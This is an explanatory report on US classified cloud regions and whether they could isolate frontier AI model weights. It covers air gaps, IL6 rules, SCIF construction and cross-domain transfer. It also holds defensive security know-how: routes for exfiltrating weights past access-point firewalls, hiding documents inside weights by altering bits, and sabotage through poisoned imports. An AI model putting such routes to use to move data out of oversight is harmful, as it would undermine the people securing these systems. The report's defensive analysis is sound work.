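# Air-gapped Secret and Top Secret cloud regions as isolation for frontier AI models

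## Classified networks, cloud regions and model weights

A classified region is a group of cloud data centres that a commercial provider runs solely for US government information at the Secret or Top Secret level. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run such regions, without an ordinary connection to the internet. Agencies use them to store files, run databases and rent computing power, and lately to run large AI models. The regions also interest people who worry that a foreign intelligence service might copy the most capable AI models. The government already pays for data centres that are off the internet and have cleared staff, so perhaps a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) could run there. Public information about these regions comes mostly from government rules and the providers' product pages, and chip counts and network diagrams are generally not public.

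### Classification levels and their networks

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, sets three levels of US classification according to the harm an unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Everything else is unclassified, although some of it still carries handling rules. The Confidential level hardly matters for clouds, because a system approved for Secret can also hold Confidential material.

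Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that officials have put in a restricted compartment, usually to protect a source or a collection method. Someone with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate permission to access a compartment. The order allows only three classification levels, so SCI is not a fourth, although it often looks like one.

The order also limits what an official may classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced, and the subject must fall in a listed category. One category, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", could plausibly cover a powerful AI model. But a company's own model in its own data centre does not become classified just because its theft would hurt the country. Putting a copy in a classified region does not settle the legal status of that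 copy either.

Classified information travels on its own wide-area networks. The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) carries information up to Secret, and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries Top Secret and Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). The Dispatch describes them as the government's two most widely used classified networks. They offer services such as email and web pages over infrastructure that the public cannot reach.

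These networks are large and have many users. JWICS began as the core network for military intelligence, and by 2019 some people were using it for nearly everything. Suzanne White, then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that year that users called on it as "the daily system" and might stay on it rather than switch back and forth to SIPRNet, according to *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh* from the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name for itself). Most publicly known compromises of JWICS came from people with legitimate access.

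### What a cloud region is

A cloud region is several data centres in one geographic area that share services, so that a customer can treat them as a single place to run software. *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) describes how Amazon's cloud business divides its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with independent power and networking. Zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, far enough that a single flood or power failure should not disable two of them, and dedicated fibre keeps copies of data synchronised within milliseconds. In an ordinary region, each zone also connects to the internet through two transit centres, but a classified region has to operate without that connection.

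Most cloud services divide into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane is the software that creates, configures and bills for resources. When a customer requests a virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical computer with room, attaches a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the security rules. The data plane does the work the customer wanted, such as running the machine and reading and writing to its disk. AWS designs them so that a machine already running keeps running if the control plane fails.

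The control plane matters for security because anyone who controls it can reconfigure or delete much of what a customer owns, including the storage that holds a model. An ordinary region can rely on a few management services in other regions, but a region with no outside connection needs its own copy of everything required to run it, and people with access to maintain that copy.

AWS also groups its regions into partitions, each with a separate identity system. A login from one partition does not work in another, and features that copy data between regions do not work across partitions. This boundary is strict, but it is enforced in software and does not require a partition to be offline. AWS's commercial regions, for example, form their own partition and are on the internet.

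### Three senses of separation

For a classified region, an air gap is the absence of any ordinary network connection between the region and the internet. Older definitions are stricter. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data cross between them only by hand, under human control; the example is a person carrying a disk across a room. The glossary for US national security systems, which NIST's *logical perimeter* entry reproduces, uses the term for the point where an appropriate authority reliably reviews a system's output before outsiders receive it. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

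Both older definitions require a person to transfer data between networks, but real classified systems do not always work that way. A cross-domain solution is an approved system that checks data and passes it, sometimes automatically, between networks of different classification. If an automatic one connects a classified region to an unclassified network, the region does not meet Shirey's definition, even though nobody inside can open a public web page and nobody outside can log in.

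An air gap is always between two particular systems, so a classified cloud region can be air-gapped from the internet and still have a fast, permanent connection to SIPRNet. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes the popular idea of an air-gapped computer, one that cannot connect to any other by wire or radio. No cloud region could fit that description, because customers must connect to a cloud to use it.

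Descriptions of these regions tend to run together three different arrangements:

- **Physical disconnection from the internet.** No cable, radio link or router joins the region to the public network. An attacker sitting at a computer elsewhere in the world has no address to aim at.
- **A private link to a classified network.** The region has a working network connection, but to SIPRNet or JWICS. Anyone with a foothold on that network, including a dishonest employee, has at least a path towards the region's front door.
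- **Logical separation on shared hardware.** Several customers' programs run on the same physical machines, and software keeps them apart. A flaw in that software could let one customer's program reach another's data.

The rules for Secret clouds combine all three. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarizes the requirements for IL6, the Defense Department's authorization level for cloud services that hold information up to Secret. The infrastructure must be dedicated and form a closed environment whose processing, storage and management functions connect only to SIPRNet. Customers outside the federal government must be on physically separate equipment, but logical separation is enough between federal customers. This rule would therefore allow a frontier model in a Secret region to share hardware with the workloads of unrelated agencies, unless a contract prohibited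 it.

The public description of Top Secret regions is less detailed. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud and, on the same page, high-bandwidth private links from customers' own networks. Both can be true if the isolation is from the internet and Amazon's other regions. The page does not name the network those links connect to, but it is presumably JWICS.

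### Weights, training and serving

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A much shorter description, called the architecture, specifies how to combine them. To train the model, the developer runs text through it, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. The arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Serving, or inference, uses the finished weights to answer requests.

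Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), says that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years and a reported $78 million, while producing a thousand tokens (word fragments) with the finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief who has the weights can skip the training and needs only some accelerators and knowledge of the architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights.

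The weights also have to be physically present wherever the model runs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the computation needs direct access to the values of the inputs and the weights. Encryption can protect weights in storage and on the way to the chip, but they must be decrypted there for the computation. An agency that wants a frontier model on a network with no route to the outside therefore cannot call a copy at the developer's data centre and must have a complete copy brought onto the network.

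How big is that copy? The size of the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A trillion parameters at one byte each is close to the size of some real models. The leading US developers generally do not publish their parameter counts, but developers of openly downloadable models do. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters stored at eight bits, or one byte, each. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a deployment guide from an open-source serving project, lists 16 Nvidia H800 accelerators as the smallest installation on that chip. Each H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill twelve and a half of them. The remaining memory holds the text the model is working on and other temporary data.

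Developers can shrink the file by storing each number at lower precision. The same trillion-parameter model takes two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and half a terabyte at half a byte. In practice, this rule slightly underestimates the size. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits, or half a byte, which should come to 1.4 terabytes, but the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded it and measured 1.56. Part of the excess is a scaling factor stored with each small block of numbers, and the rest is presumably parts of the model kept at higher precision. In AMD's memory table for the same model, the weights take up about 205 gigabytes on each of eight accelerators, or 1.64 terabytes in total.

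Published parameter counts can mislead for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may need a different fraction. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, took roughly 70 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary model with 4 billion took roughly 17. The total parameter count is therefore the number to use when assessing storage, transfer and theft.

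A terabyte of model weights fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a network running at one gigabit per second. RAND counts the large size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since moving that much data without permission is easier to notice than moving a document. Size only helps if someone is monitoring outgoing data, and it does not help much against a person who carries the weights out on a portable drive.

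### Reasons to isolate a model

A developer that wants isolation mainly to prevent theft of model weights needs to restrict outbound data. Text responses are tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, so a system could in principle answer questions continuously over a connection with too little bandwidth to copy the weights out. Commercial use makes isolation difficult because, as RAND points out, most uses of these models require them to be constantly available online. Even if a copy in a classified region is very hard to reach, a thief could target another copy of the same weights that serves paying customers over the internet.

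Preventing sabotage requires controlling what enters the isolated network. An attacker who cannot read anything inside may still be able to corrupt a software update, a shipment of chips or the data a model learns from. A data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, can be pointed inwards to stop secrets leaving, but it will still let a poisoned file in. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of draft NIST guidance, data centres sometimes use air gaps to keep training data untainted. An air gap used for this purpose must be combined with careful inspection of whatever crosses it.

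Classified regions exist to protect secret data. An analyst may want a model to read intelligence reports, and those reports cannot go to a server on the internet. The weights may need no protection in this case, because the model could be one that anybody can download. The secrets would be in the documents, the questions and the answers. Under the 2009 order, unclassified items can become classified in combination if together they reveal something new, and an analyst would ask a model to combine items. If someone later trains the model on secret documents, the weights may hold traces of them and would probably need the same handling as the documents.

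The government also wants to prevent outside interference with the AI systems it uses, an aim that a developer may not fully share. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also calls for a plan that should include advanced AI computing facilities with high security requirements, and for partnerships to help companies protect their own models. A copy that the vendor cannot access helps prevent interference, but a developer worried about theft or misuse might prefer a copy it can still monitor.

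These purposes affect how a facility is built. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier models from the most capable states, starts from the US rules for buildings that hold compartmented intelligence. Which of those rules would apply depends on whether the operator fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas and misbehaviour by the AI itself. The standard's main use case is a developer running AI researchers internally. A government region, by contrast, serves agencies across a large classified network, and its designers had government documents in mind before model weights.

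It is an open question how well a classified cloud region would work as isolation for a frontier AI model. The answer depends partly on whether anyone can serve, or even train, such a model there, given the accelerators, software updates, cleared staff and official approvals required. It also depends on which attackers would find the weights harder to steal there than in a well-defended commercial data centre.

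## How the four providers build and separate their classified regions

A classified region is close to a second copy of its provider's public cloud, built on separate machines in separate buildings. The Defense Department expects this at the Secret level (IL6). The Defense Information Systems Agency's security requirements guide, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), describes IL6 infrastructure as an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial offering. The provider can sell that copy only under contract to the Defense Department or another federal agency. Public documents describe Top Secret regions in much less detail, and most of that detail comes from the providers' marketing.

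The buildings, servers and management systems are physically separate from the public cloud, but the fibre may not be. Inside the region, the providers separate customers from one another mostly with software.

### Site and building

DISA requires government data to stay in places under exclusive US legal jurisdiction. That normally means the fifty states, the District of Columbia and outlying US territories, although a military base abroad can qualify. At IL6, the building also needs approval for work at or above the classification level of the data inside. Below IL6, the separation rules apply to the equipment but not to the room that houses it.

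DISA allows an arrangement it calls "virtually on-premises", in which the department treats equipment in a commercial data centre as if it were on a military base. The equipment can go in a cage, a separate room or, at a minimum, locked cabinets. An automated system must log everyone who enters and leaves, and the building's owner must monitor the space from outside with cameras and an intrusion alarm. IL6 clouds can use this arrangement, though classified systems may need stronger physical protection. In principle, a Secret cloud could be one room in a larger commercial building. The big providers describe larger facilities. AWS, for example, says each availability zone in its Top Secret regions consists of discrete data centres.

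Compartmented intelligence needs a stricter kind of building, a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the policy for SCIFs, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details. According to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), one reason for the specification is reciprocity, which lets agencies across all 17 parts of the intelligence community accept each other's buildings.

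The walls, floor and ceiling of a SCIF must be solid and joined to each other to form a continuous perimeter, which extends above any false ceiling and below any raised floor. This matters in a data centre, where the space under the floor often holds cables or cooling and could otherwise be a way in. Doors, ducts and cable openings are part of the perimeter and need their own protection.

Intrusion detection systems monitor a SCIF when nobody is watching it. According to KL Security's *SCIF Container Series*, a vendor's guide, the sensors must be inside the SCIF unless the accrediting official approves external ones in sealed metal housings. The guide also limits false alarms to one per 30 days in each alarm zone, presumably because guards stop responding to frequent false alarms. If a system exceeds the limit, someone has to find the cause and document the repair.

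The most unusual requirement concerns the unintended emissions of electronic equipment, from which an adversary with the right receiver can sometimes recover information. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study of this problem and the measures against it, such as metal shielding that blocks radio waves. These measures are not required for every SCIF, according to Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a company that writes about SCIF construction. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* explains that a certified TEMPEST specialist assesses each project and directs any shielding design. The wider choice of security measures depends on the facility's purpose, its location and the risk of surveillance. A data hall in the middle of a large guarded site might need less shielding than a rented floor in a city. No provider publishes which of these measures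 its classified regions use.

The companies also differ in how they describe their compliance. Microsoft claims ICD 705 facilities for both its Secret and Top Secret clouds. On its product page, Oracle mentions the standard only for its Top Secret data centres, but an Oracle data sheet (2024) applies it to all of its National Security Regions. Amazon's announcement of its second Top Secret region cites ICD 503, which covers the approval of information systems, but not ICD 705. The omission probably means little, since a region that holds compartmented intelligence would have to meet ICD 705 anyway.

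### Servers, storage and fibre

The IL6 rule on dedicated infrastructure covers the servers, the storage, the network between them and the systems that manage them. DISA also forbids operators of on-premises IL6 clouds to reuse storage hardware at a lower classification, so a drive that once held a model's weights could not go back into the operator's commercial stock. When these operators retire a storage device, they must make its data irretrievable by a method from the National Security Agency (NSA).

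Separate servers can still come from the same supply chain as other servers. A region that closely copies the commercial cloud probably contains many of the same components, with the same flaws. Google partly addresses this with a dedicated team that looks for vulnerabilities in selected hardware components of its air-gapped cloud, as Palmer writes in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*.

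Physical separation is harder to establish from public documents for fibre than for any other layer. A private connection may run over a shared cable. DISA lets a provider that manages an IL6 cloud from another site use a private link over "black transport", meaning lines that carry classified traffic only in encrypted form. Microsoft offers its Secret customers a direct private connection or one arranged by a separate connectivity provider. Encrypted classified traffic may therefore travel over ordinary commercial fibre, where an eavesdropper could record it but would need to break the encryption to read it. Amazon's customers can copy data between Top Secret regions more than 1,000 miles apart, and the company does not disclose whose fibre carries it.

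A Secret region also has to connect to its users. Under the older rule, which Microsoft still quotes, an IL6 cloud connects only to SIPRNet. The current guide is slightly looser and allows access through private SIPRNet connections or circuits approved under CNSSP-11, a national policy on security products. But DISA still requires Defense Department IL6 clouds, including the networks that manage them, to be closed SIPRNet enclaves, which are sections of SIPRNet with their own boundary defences.

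The region connects to a network with many users, though not to the internet. Eligible IL6 customers include military organizations, civilian agencies with connected Secret networks, partner networks and some defence contractors.

A cloud access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring equipment, sits between the cloud and the rest of SIPRNet. Its main purpose is to protect the network from the cloud. The firewall lets network users send requests to the cloud and receive replies, but it blocks connections that start in the cloud unless someone has specifically authorized them. DISA states that the access point does not protect the application inside the cloud. The customer must protect it, or the provider must if it runs the application as a finished service.

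This arrangement is not ideal for protecting model weights. A hijacked server in the region would have trouble opening a connection to a computer elsewhere on SIPRNet. But an attacker on SIPRNet with a stolen login to the storage could request the weights file, and the firewall would treat the file as an ordinary reply. The access point must include intrusion detection, which might notice a terabyte leaving. The guide's list of basic capabilities doesn't include a cap on how much data can leave in a given time, though an operator could add one.

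### Control plane, logins and keys

The control plane is physically separate at IL6, which is probably the biggest difference from the government clouds for unclassified work. At IL4 and IL5, which cover sensitive unclassified information, a provider can manage the government's service from systems that connect to its corporate network and the internet and may extend worldwide. At IL6, the management systems must be on SIPRNet, either in the same enclave as the cloud or in another one. If the provider follows these rules, an attacker who breaks into its ordinary management network has no route from there into the Secret region.

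Oracle gives the most detailed public account of how it isolates its classified regions. Its National Security Regions have no connection to the internet or to Oracle's internal networks, and connect only to isolated networks that the government specifies, such as SIPRNet and JWICS. Staff run them from separate operations centres, which only people with government clearances may enter. The support ticket system is also on the classified networks. Software updates still enter from outside through cross-domain solutions.

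Inside the region, however, all tenants (the customers sharing a cloud) depend on the same control plane. A fault in it, or a dishonest operator with enough access to it, could affect an agency that has made no mistakes in running its own servers.

Amazon's partitions keep logins separate, while Google's air-gapped cloud can accept users from an agency's existing login system, using standard protocols that let one system confirm a user's identity to another. Palmer presents this as a feature, and most agencies would want it because their users don't need another password. But the cloud then relies on a system outside it, so someone who can forge or steal an agency login may get whatever access that login has in the region.

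Encryption keys get much stricter treatment. DISA wants data in storage to be encrypted with keys that the Defense Department alone controls, and allows three ways to do it:

- The customer keeps the keys in its own equipment on a Defense Department network.
- The customer orders a dedicated hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for keys, and manages it without the provider's involvement.
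- The customer uses the provider's key management service, after the NSA has evaluated and approved it. The evaluation takes at least three months.

With any of these, a provider's employee who copies a storage disk should get only encrypted data. The customer can also delete data without the provider's help by destroying the key, which leaves every stored copy unreadable. If an application cannot work this way, the customer has to analyse the risk, and its authorizing official has to accept it.

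These protections cover a model's weights only in storage, not while the model is running. The rule also gives the keys to the government customer, so a developer that wanted to control the keys to its own weights would probably have to negotiate for that control.

### Tenants

IL6 is most permissive in its rules on tenants, which let federal agencies share machines. DISA warns that flaws in virtualization, programming interfaces and management systems could open a back door to a customer's data or give the provider's privileged staff access to it. It still accepts logical separation between federal customers, presumably because giving every agency its own hardware would defeat much of the purpose of a cloud.

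Providers try to strengthen the software boundary. Oracle says it redesigned its virtualization system to reduce attacks through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. A frontier model might avoid part of this problem because of its size. One that needs sixteen accelerators to run will probably occupy whole machines, with no other agency's programs running beside it. It would still share the storage systems, internal network and control plane unless the contract required otherwise.

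State and local governments and the public are clearly outside the federal government and need separate equipment, but the status of defence contractors is less certain. DISA lists contractors that run Secret systems for the department as eligible IL6 customers, and with approval they may also keep their general Secret material there. The guide is unclear about whether these contractors belong to the federal community or need their own servers.

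AWS announced Secret Cloud for Industry on June 30, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The service lets cleared contractors run their own classified workloads. Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public sector cloud business, told customers they would be using "the same classified infrastructure trusted by the Department of War". Amazon does not specify whether contractors share servers with agencies. Contractors do get private network connections from their own secure sites, so a Secret region can now be reached from company sites as well as from government networks. Anyone considering storing model weights in the region would want to know how well those companies secure their end of the connection.

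### Amazon and Microsoft: full regions

Amazon was the first of the four to open a classified region, Top Secret-East, in 2014. AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. The region is in northern Virginia, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data*, and followed a $600 million contract with the CIA. Amazon added a Secret region in 2017 and Top Secret-West in 2021. Top Secret-West is more than 1,000 miles from Top Secret-East, but Amazon did not disclose its location.

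The second Secret region, Secret-West, opened on October 22, 2025. AWS (2025) says it has multiple availability zones and is closer to users in the western United States. Amazon launched its 2026 contractor service in the older Secret region, now called Secret-East. Northrop Grumman, the first contractor to use the service, would otherwise have needed months to buy and install hardware for its initial workload. All of these regions may grow considerably if Amazon completes its planned 1.3 gigawatts of additional government computing capacity.

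Microsoft has three Secret regions, each more than 500 miles from the others. It offers them to the military, intelligence agencies, civilian departments and government partners working in Secret enclaves. Its Top Secret cloud followed in August 2021, according to Defense One. Microsoft says that cloud has multiple geographically separate regions but doesn't say how many.

The distance between regions is meant to keep services running through a disaster, and it does not make the regions harder to break into. It may be a slight disadvantage for secrecy, because a customer who wants a model to survive the loss of one region has to keep a second copy of the weights in another.

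A region can also open before it has all the services a customer wants. Microsoft's Secret cloud had a little over 35 services when the company announced its third region. It had 73 by the time the Top Secret cloud became generally available, and the Top Secret cloud had just over 60. This affects anyone who wants to run a large model, because its serving software may depend on storage, container or monitoring services that are not yet available in the region.

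### Google and Oracle: a region or a self-contained system

Unlike Amazon, Google does not publish a list of classified regions. Its main classified product is Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that can run without a connection to Google. In April 2024 the company received authorization to host Secret and Top Secret work for the intelligence agencies, but only Top Secret work for the Defense Department. The department granted IL6 authorization, which covers Secret work, in May 2025. Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*, writes that the system can run in data centres that Google manages or in "forward deployed locations", meaning close to military operations.

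The same authorization covers a much smaller product, an air-gapped appliance that fits in a rugged carrying case and can stay disconnected indefinitely. Google Cloud says in its configuration guide that the appliance serves only one tenant and that Defense Department customers have sole custody of it and its data. It comes with speech recognition, translation and text-reading models, which are useful to a soldier with a captured document but are far smaller than a frontier model.

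Authorization is also granted service by service. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which the company last reviewed in April 2026, lists the individual features that have IL6 approval, including backups and the pricing calculator.

Oracle sells both large and small versions. In September 2020, it announced its National Security Regions for Secret and Top Secret work (Oracle, 2020). In February 2022, it reported that Defense Department assessors had approved them for some of the Air Force's most sensitive data. The statement, reproduced as Content Engine LLC's *US DoD Accredits Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) for Top Secret Missions* (2022), mentions "multiple" regions, again without a number. Oracle also sells a similar product, Isolated Regions, to other governments and private companies for use on their own premises or in a rented data centre. Singapore's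 armed forces are a customer.

Oracle gives unusually specific delivery times. An Isolated Region takes about 12 months and comes with more than 100 services. A single-rack isolated system, which Oracle calls Compute Cloud@Customer Isolated, takes six to eight weeks, and portable devices take two to four weeks. All of them support the same programming interfaces, so customers can start with a small system and move to a larger one later.

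A full region and a small system offer different kinds of isolation. The region has more computing power, more services and a permanent professional staff, but it also has many tenants and a permanent connection to a large network. A rack or appliance at the customer's site can have a single tenant and no outside connection, which is much closer to the older definitions of an air gap. But the customer has to guard it, somebody has to bring in the updates, and a thief can carry off a rugged case.

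Oracle's rack can include GPUs, but the product page doesn't list their type or number. Sixteen of the accelerators in the earlier example would normally fill two servers, so a rack is not obviously too small for a frontier model, though it would serve far fewer users than a region could.

The table compares what the four companies have published about their US classified clouds. The last column covers only their announcements and product pages for these clouds, which are a poor guide to how many chips the clouds contain.

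| Provider | Levels | Number of classified regions | Delivery | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Secret and Top Secret | Four: two Secret, two Top Secret | Full regions that Amazon runs | Not named |
| Microsoft | Secret and Top Secret | Three Secret; "multiple" Top Secret | Full regions that Microsoft runs | Not named |
| Google | Secret and Top Secret | Not published | Self-contained cloud in Google's data centres or at forward sites; portable appliance | Not named, though Google offers its Gemini models at both levels |
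| Oracle | Secret and Top Secret | "Multiple" | Full regions that Oracle runs; also single racks and portable devices | GPUs, without types or numbers |

### Newer projects

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI developers, and the defence contractor Leidos announced on July 30, 2026 that they plan to put CoreWeave's platform in SCIF-accredited data centres for intelligence and defence agencies. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that Leidos will handle the accreditation and secure architecture, which a commercial cloud company cannot supply by itself. Unlike the four established providers, CoreWeave specializes in AI computing, and it intends to support training as well as serving. CoreWeave writes that it "plans to offer" the service, so it does not yet count as a working classified region.

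On June 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, launched a cloud with Amazon for information that is both Secret and Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a legal category for nuclear weapons information, with its own access rules under the Atomic Energy Act. NNSA (2026) describes the cloud as the first with agency-wide authorization for such material. It will connect distant laboratories, production plants and other sites, and will run some of the agency's AI work. The agency has not disclosed whether the cloud uses Amazon's existing Secret regions or separate hardware.

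## How software, data and weights cross the boundary

A classified region regularly needs security patches, new cloud features and customers' files from outside. If it serves a frontier model, it also needs new weights whenever the agency wants a newer version. These can't be downloaded in the ordinary way, so someone carries them in on a drive or sends them through a cross-domain solution, after officials approve the route.

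### Up is easier than down

Information can move to a higher classification level much more freely than it can move down. Copying a public document onto a Secret network reveals no secrets, because everyone who can read it there could already read it outside. A file that leaves the Secret network could expose secrets to people without clearances, so someone must first confirm that it contains none.

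David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned this idea into a mathematical model in the 1970s. A program in their model may not read data above its own level or write data to a lower one. Kenneth Biba soon produced a similar model for integrity, or protection against unauthorized changes, with the rules reversed. A trusted program may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted program may not write to a trusted system.

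Classified networks mostly follow the Bell-LaPadula model, which restricts the flow of data out to less classified networks. This helps keep weights secret, because a thief has to get about a terabyte out. It protects less against sabotage, because a saboteur only has to get something in, and operators bring in software and data all the time. Biba's integrity rules would forbid almost every software update from the internet side. No operator could work that way, so they inspect what arrives and accept some risk.

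The rule applies only to transfers between classification levels. If someone copies weights from a Secret region to a Secret computer elsewhere on SIPRNet, the weights stay at the same level and do not pass through a cross-domain solution.

A model's weights probably cross the boundary only once, into the classified region. The developer's original file is normally unclassified, so moving it in breaks no secrecy rule. Bringing it back out, or bringing out a version that an agency has trained further, would require evidence that it holds nothing classified. Reviewers can't get that evidence by reading the file, as they could with a ten-page report, because it may contain a trillion numbers. Someone could hide 1.25 gigabytes of documents in a trillion-parameter model by changing one bit in every hundredth parameter, probably with little effect on the model's answers.

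### Inside a cross-domain solution

The most widely deployed type of cross-domain solution lets someone at a high-side computer operate a low-side one, according to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024). It sends keystrokes and mouse movements down and a picture of the screen up, but doesn't transfer files. An analyst could use a commercial chatbot this way, but could not type anything classified into it. Moving software or weights requires a transfer solution, which sends data in one or both directions and filters it on the way.

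A cross-domain solution connects networks that would otherwise have no connection, and lets through only a few kinds of data. Unlike a firewall, which normally connects networks at the same security level and blocks some of the traffic between them, it does not forward ordinary network packets.

The simplest one-way device is a data diode. AWS (2020) describes a common design, a single strand of optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so even an attacker who controls every computer on the high side cannot send data back through it. Two-way transfers use a data guard, typically one server with a hardened operating system and a separate network card for each side. A guard enforces the direction and content of traffic in software, so a software flaw matters more than it would with a diode.

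A diode also breaks most ordinary network software. When two computers exchange a file over the internet, the receiver keeps confirming what has arrived, and the sender resends whatever got lost. A diode blocks those confirmations. The usual solution is a protocol break, which the vendor Owl Cyber Defense describes on its page *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*. Equipment on the sending side ends the normal connection and extracts the contents, and equipment on the receiving side starts a new connection to deliver them. This should stop attacks that depend on malformed network packets, but an attack inside the file still gets through.

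Filters are supposed to catch the second kind. The most detailed public example is Microsoft's Azure Data Transfer, whose programming interface appears in Pulumi's *FlowProfile* (2025), documentation from a company that makes cloud management tools. In the preview version, a customer can configure six sets of rules:

- antivirus scanning, with Microsoft's own product, an open-source one or both
- limits on archives such as zip files, including how large they may become when unpacked
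- minimum and maximum file sizes
- lists of permitted or forbidden file types
- searches for forbidden text
- checks that structured XML data matches an expected layout

A file that fails any active rule does not cross, but every rule set is optional and antivirus scanning is off by default. These are the settings customers can see, and Microsoft may apply further checks. At least one category, software artifacts, is subject to a policy from the NSA's cross-domain office.

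Some files need human review. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce the NIST control that allows this review to replace or supplement automatic filters when software cannot make the whole decision. Under their draft standard, flagged files, errors and ambiguous cases go to reviewers. Microsoft's service also has a place for quarantined files, according to its *IPipeline Interface*.

According to Microsoft, Azure Data Transfer also logs whether each object has arrived, failed or is still in transit. These logs help investigators after an incident, but if a poisoned file passes every filter, the system logs it as a successful transfer.

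### The NSA's Raise the Bar programme

The NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office sets the security requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it also advises agencies' chief information officers and studies threats to these systems. Its main programme, Raise the Bar, is a set of requirements for how companies and agencies design, build, assess and use cross-domain solutions. It covers all those that protect US classified information, as well as those for export.

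Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for this market, dates the first Raise the Bar standards to 2018. In January 2022, a White House memorandum required agencies to report their progress towards compliance. According to Adam, the NSA office updates the requirements every year to address new threats and flaws.

The detailed standards are on Intelink, the government's internal information-sharing service. The public pages give little more than the standards' subjects, such as filtering, architecture and remote monitoring, so they don't show whether the NSA has a specific requirement for model weights.

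A cross-domain solution must be on the office's baseline list before anyone can deploy it on a Defense Department classified network. To get onto the list, a product goes through a laboratory assessment that covers all its features, including ones the customer does not intend to use. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that its X-ARBITOR transfer system went through months of this testing.

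Each installation then needs its own approval. Adam divides the process into four phases:

1. The agency defines what it needs to move and chooses a product.
2. Engineers design and document the installation, and a laboratory tests the product if necessary.
3. Assessors test the installed system at the site and judge the remaining risk.
4. The agency monitors and patches the system, with a new accreditation every year.

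Networks for compartmented intelligence may use a different process. An agency that builds a new product because it cannot find a suitable one can expect to spend at least two to five years and millions of dollars. Buying a product already on the list, or using one that a cloud provider operates, is much quicker.

### Cloud transfer services and carried drives

Amazon and Microsoft both offer cross-domain transfer as a cloud service. Amazon does so partly because customers cannot install their own hardware in its data centres. An agency can still run its own cross-domain solution at its own site and connect it to the cloud.

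With Amazon's service, AWS Diode, the customer puts a file in a storage service on one side of the boundary and Diode delivers it to the other. As of December 2020, it existed only to support the government by controlling data on its way to classified regions, according to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020). Companies could use it to supply the government with data or services, plausibly including model weights. Diode can also carry compiled code, so a development team can send finished programs straight from its automated build system. Amazon now labels that paper as historical, but the service is still current and is listed as authorized at IL4, IL5 and IL6 in AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, the company's list of services approved for Defense Department use.

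Microsoft received IL6 authorization for Azure Data Transfer in May 2023. Foster (2023), in *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret and generally available*, described it as the first such authorization for a cloud provider that also met the Raise the Bar requirements. The service moved software from Microsoft's unclassified government cloud to its Secret cloud, and hardware enforced the one-way direction. Customers have to set up the route first. Administrators can use the service's command-line tools, hosted on PowerShell Gallery, to list pending connections, link them, and disable a single connection or a whole category of transfer.

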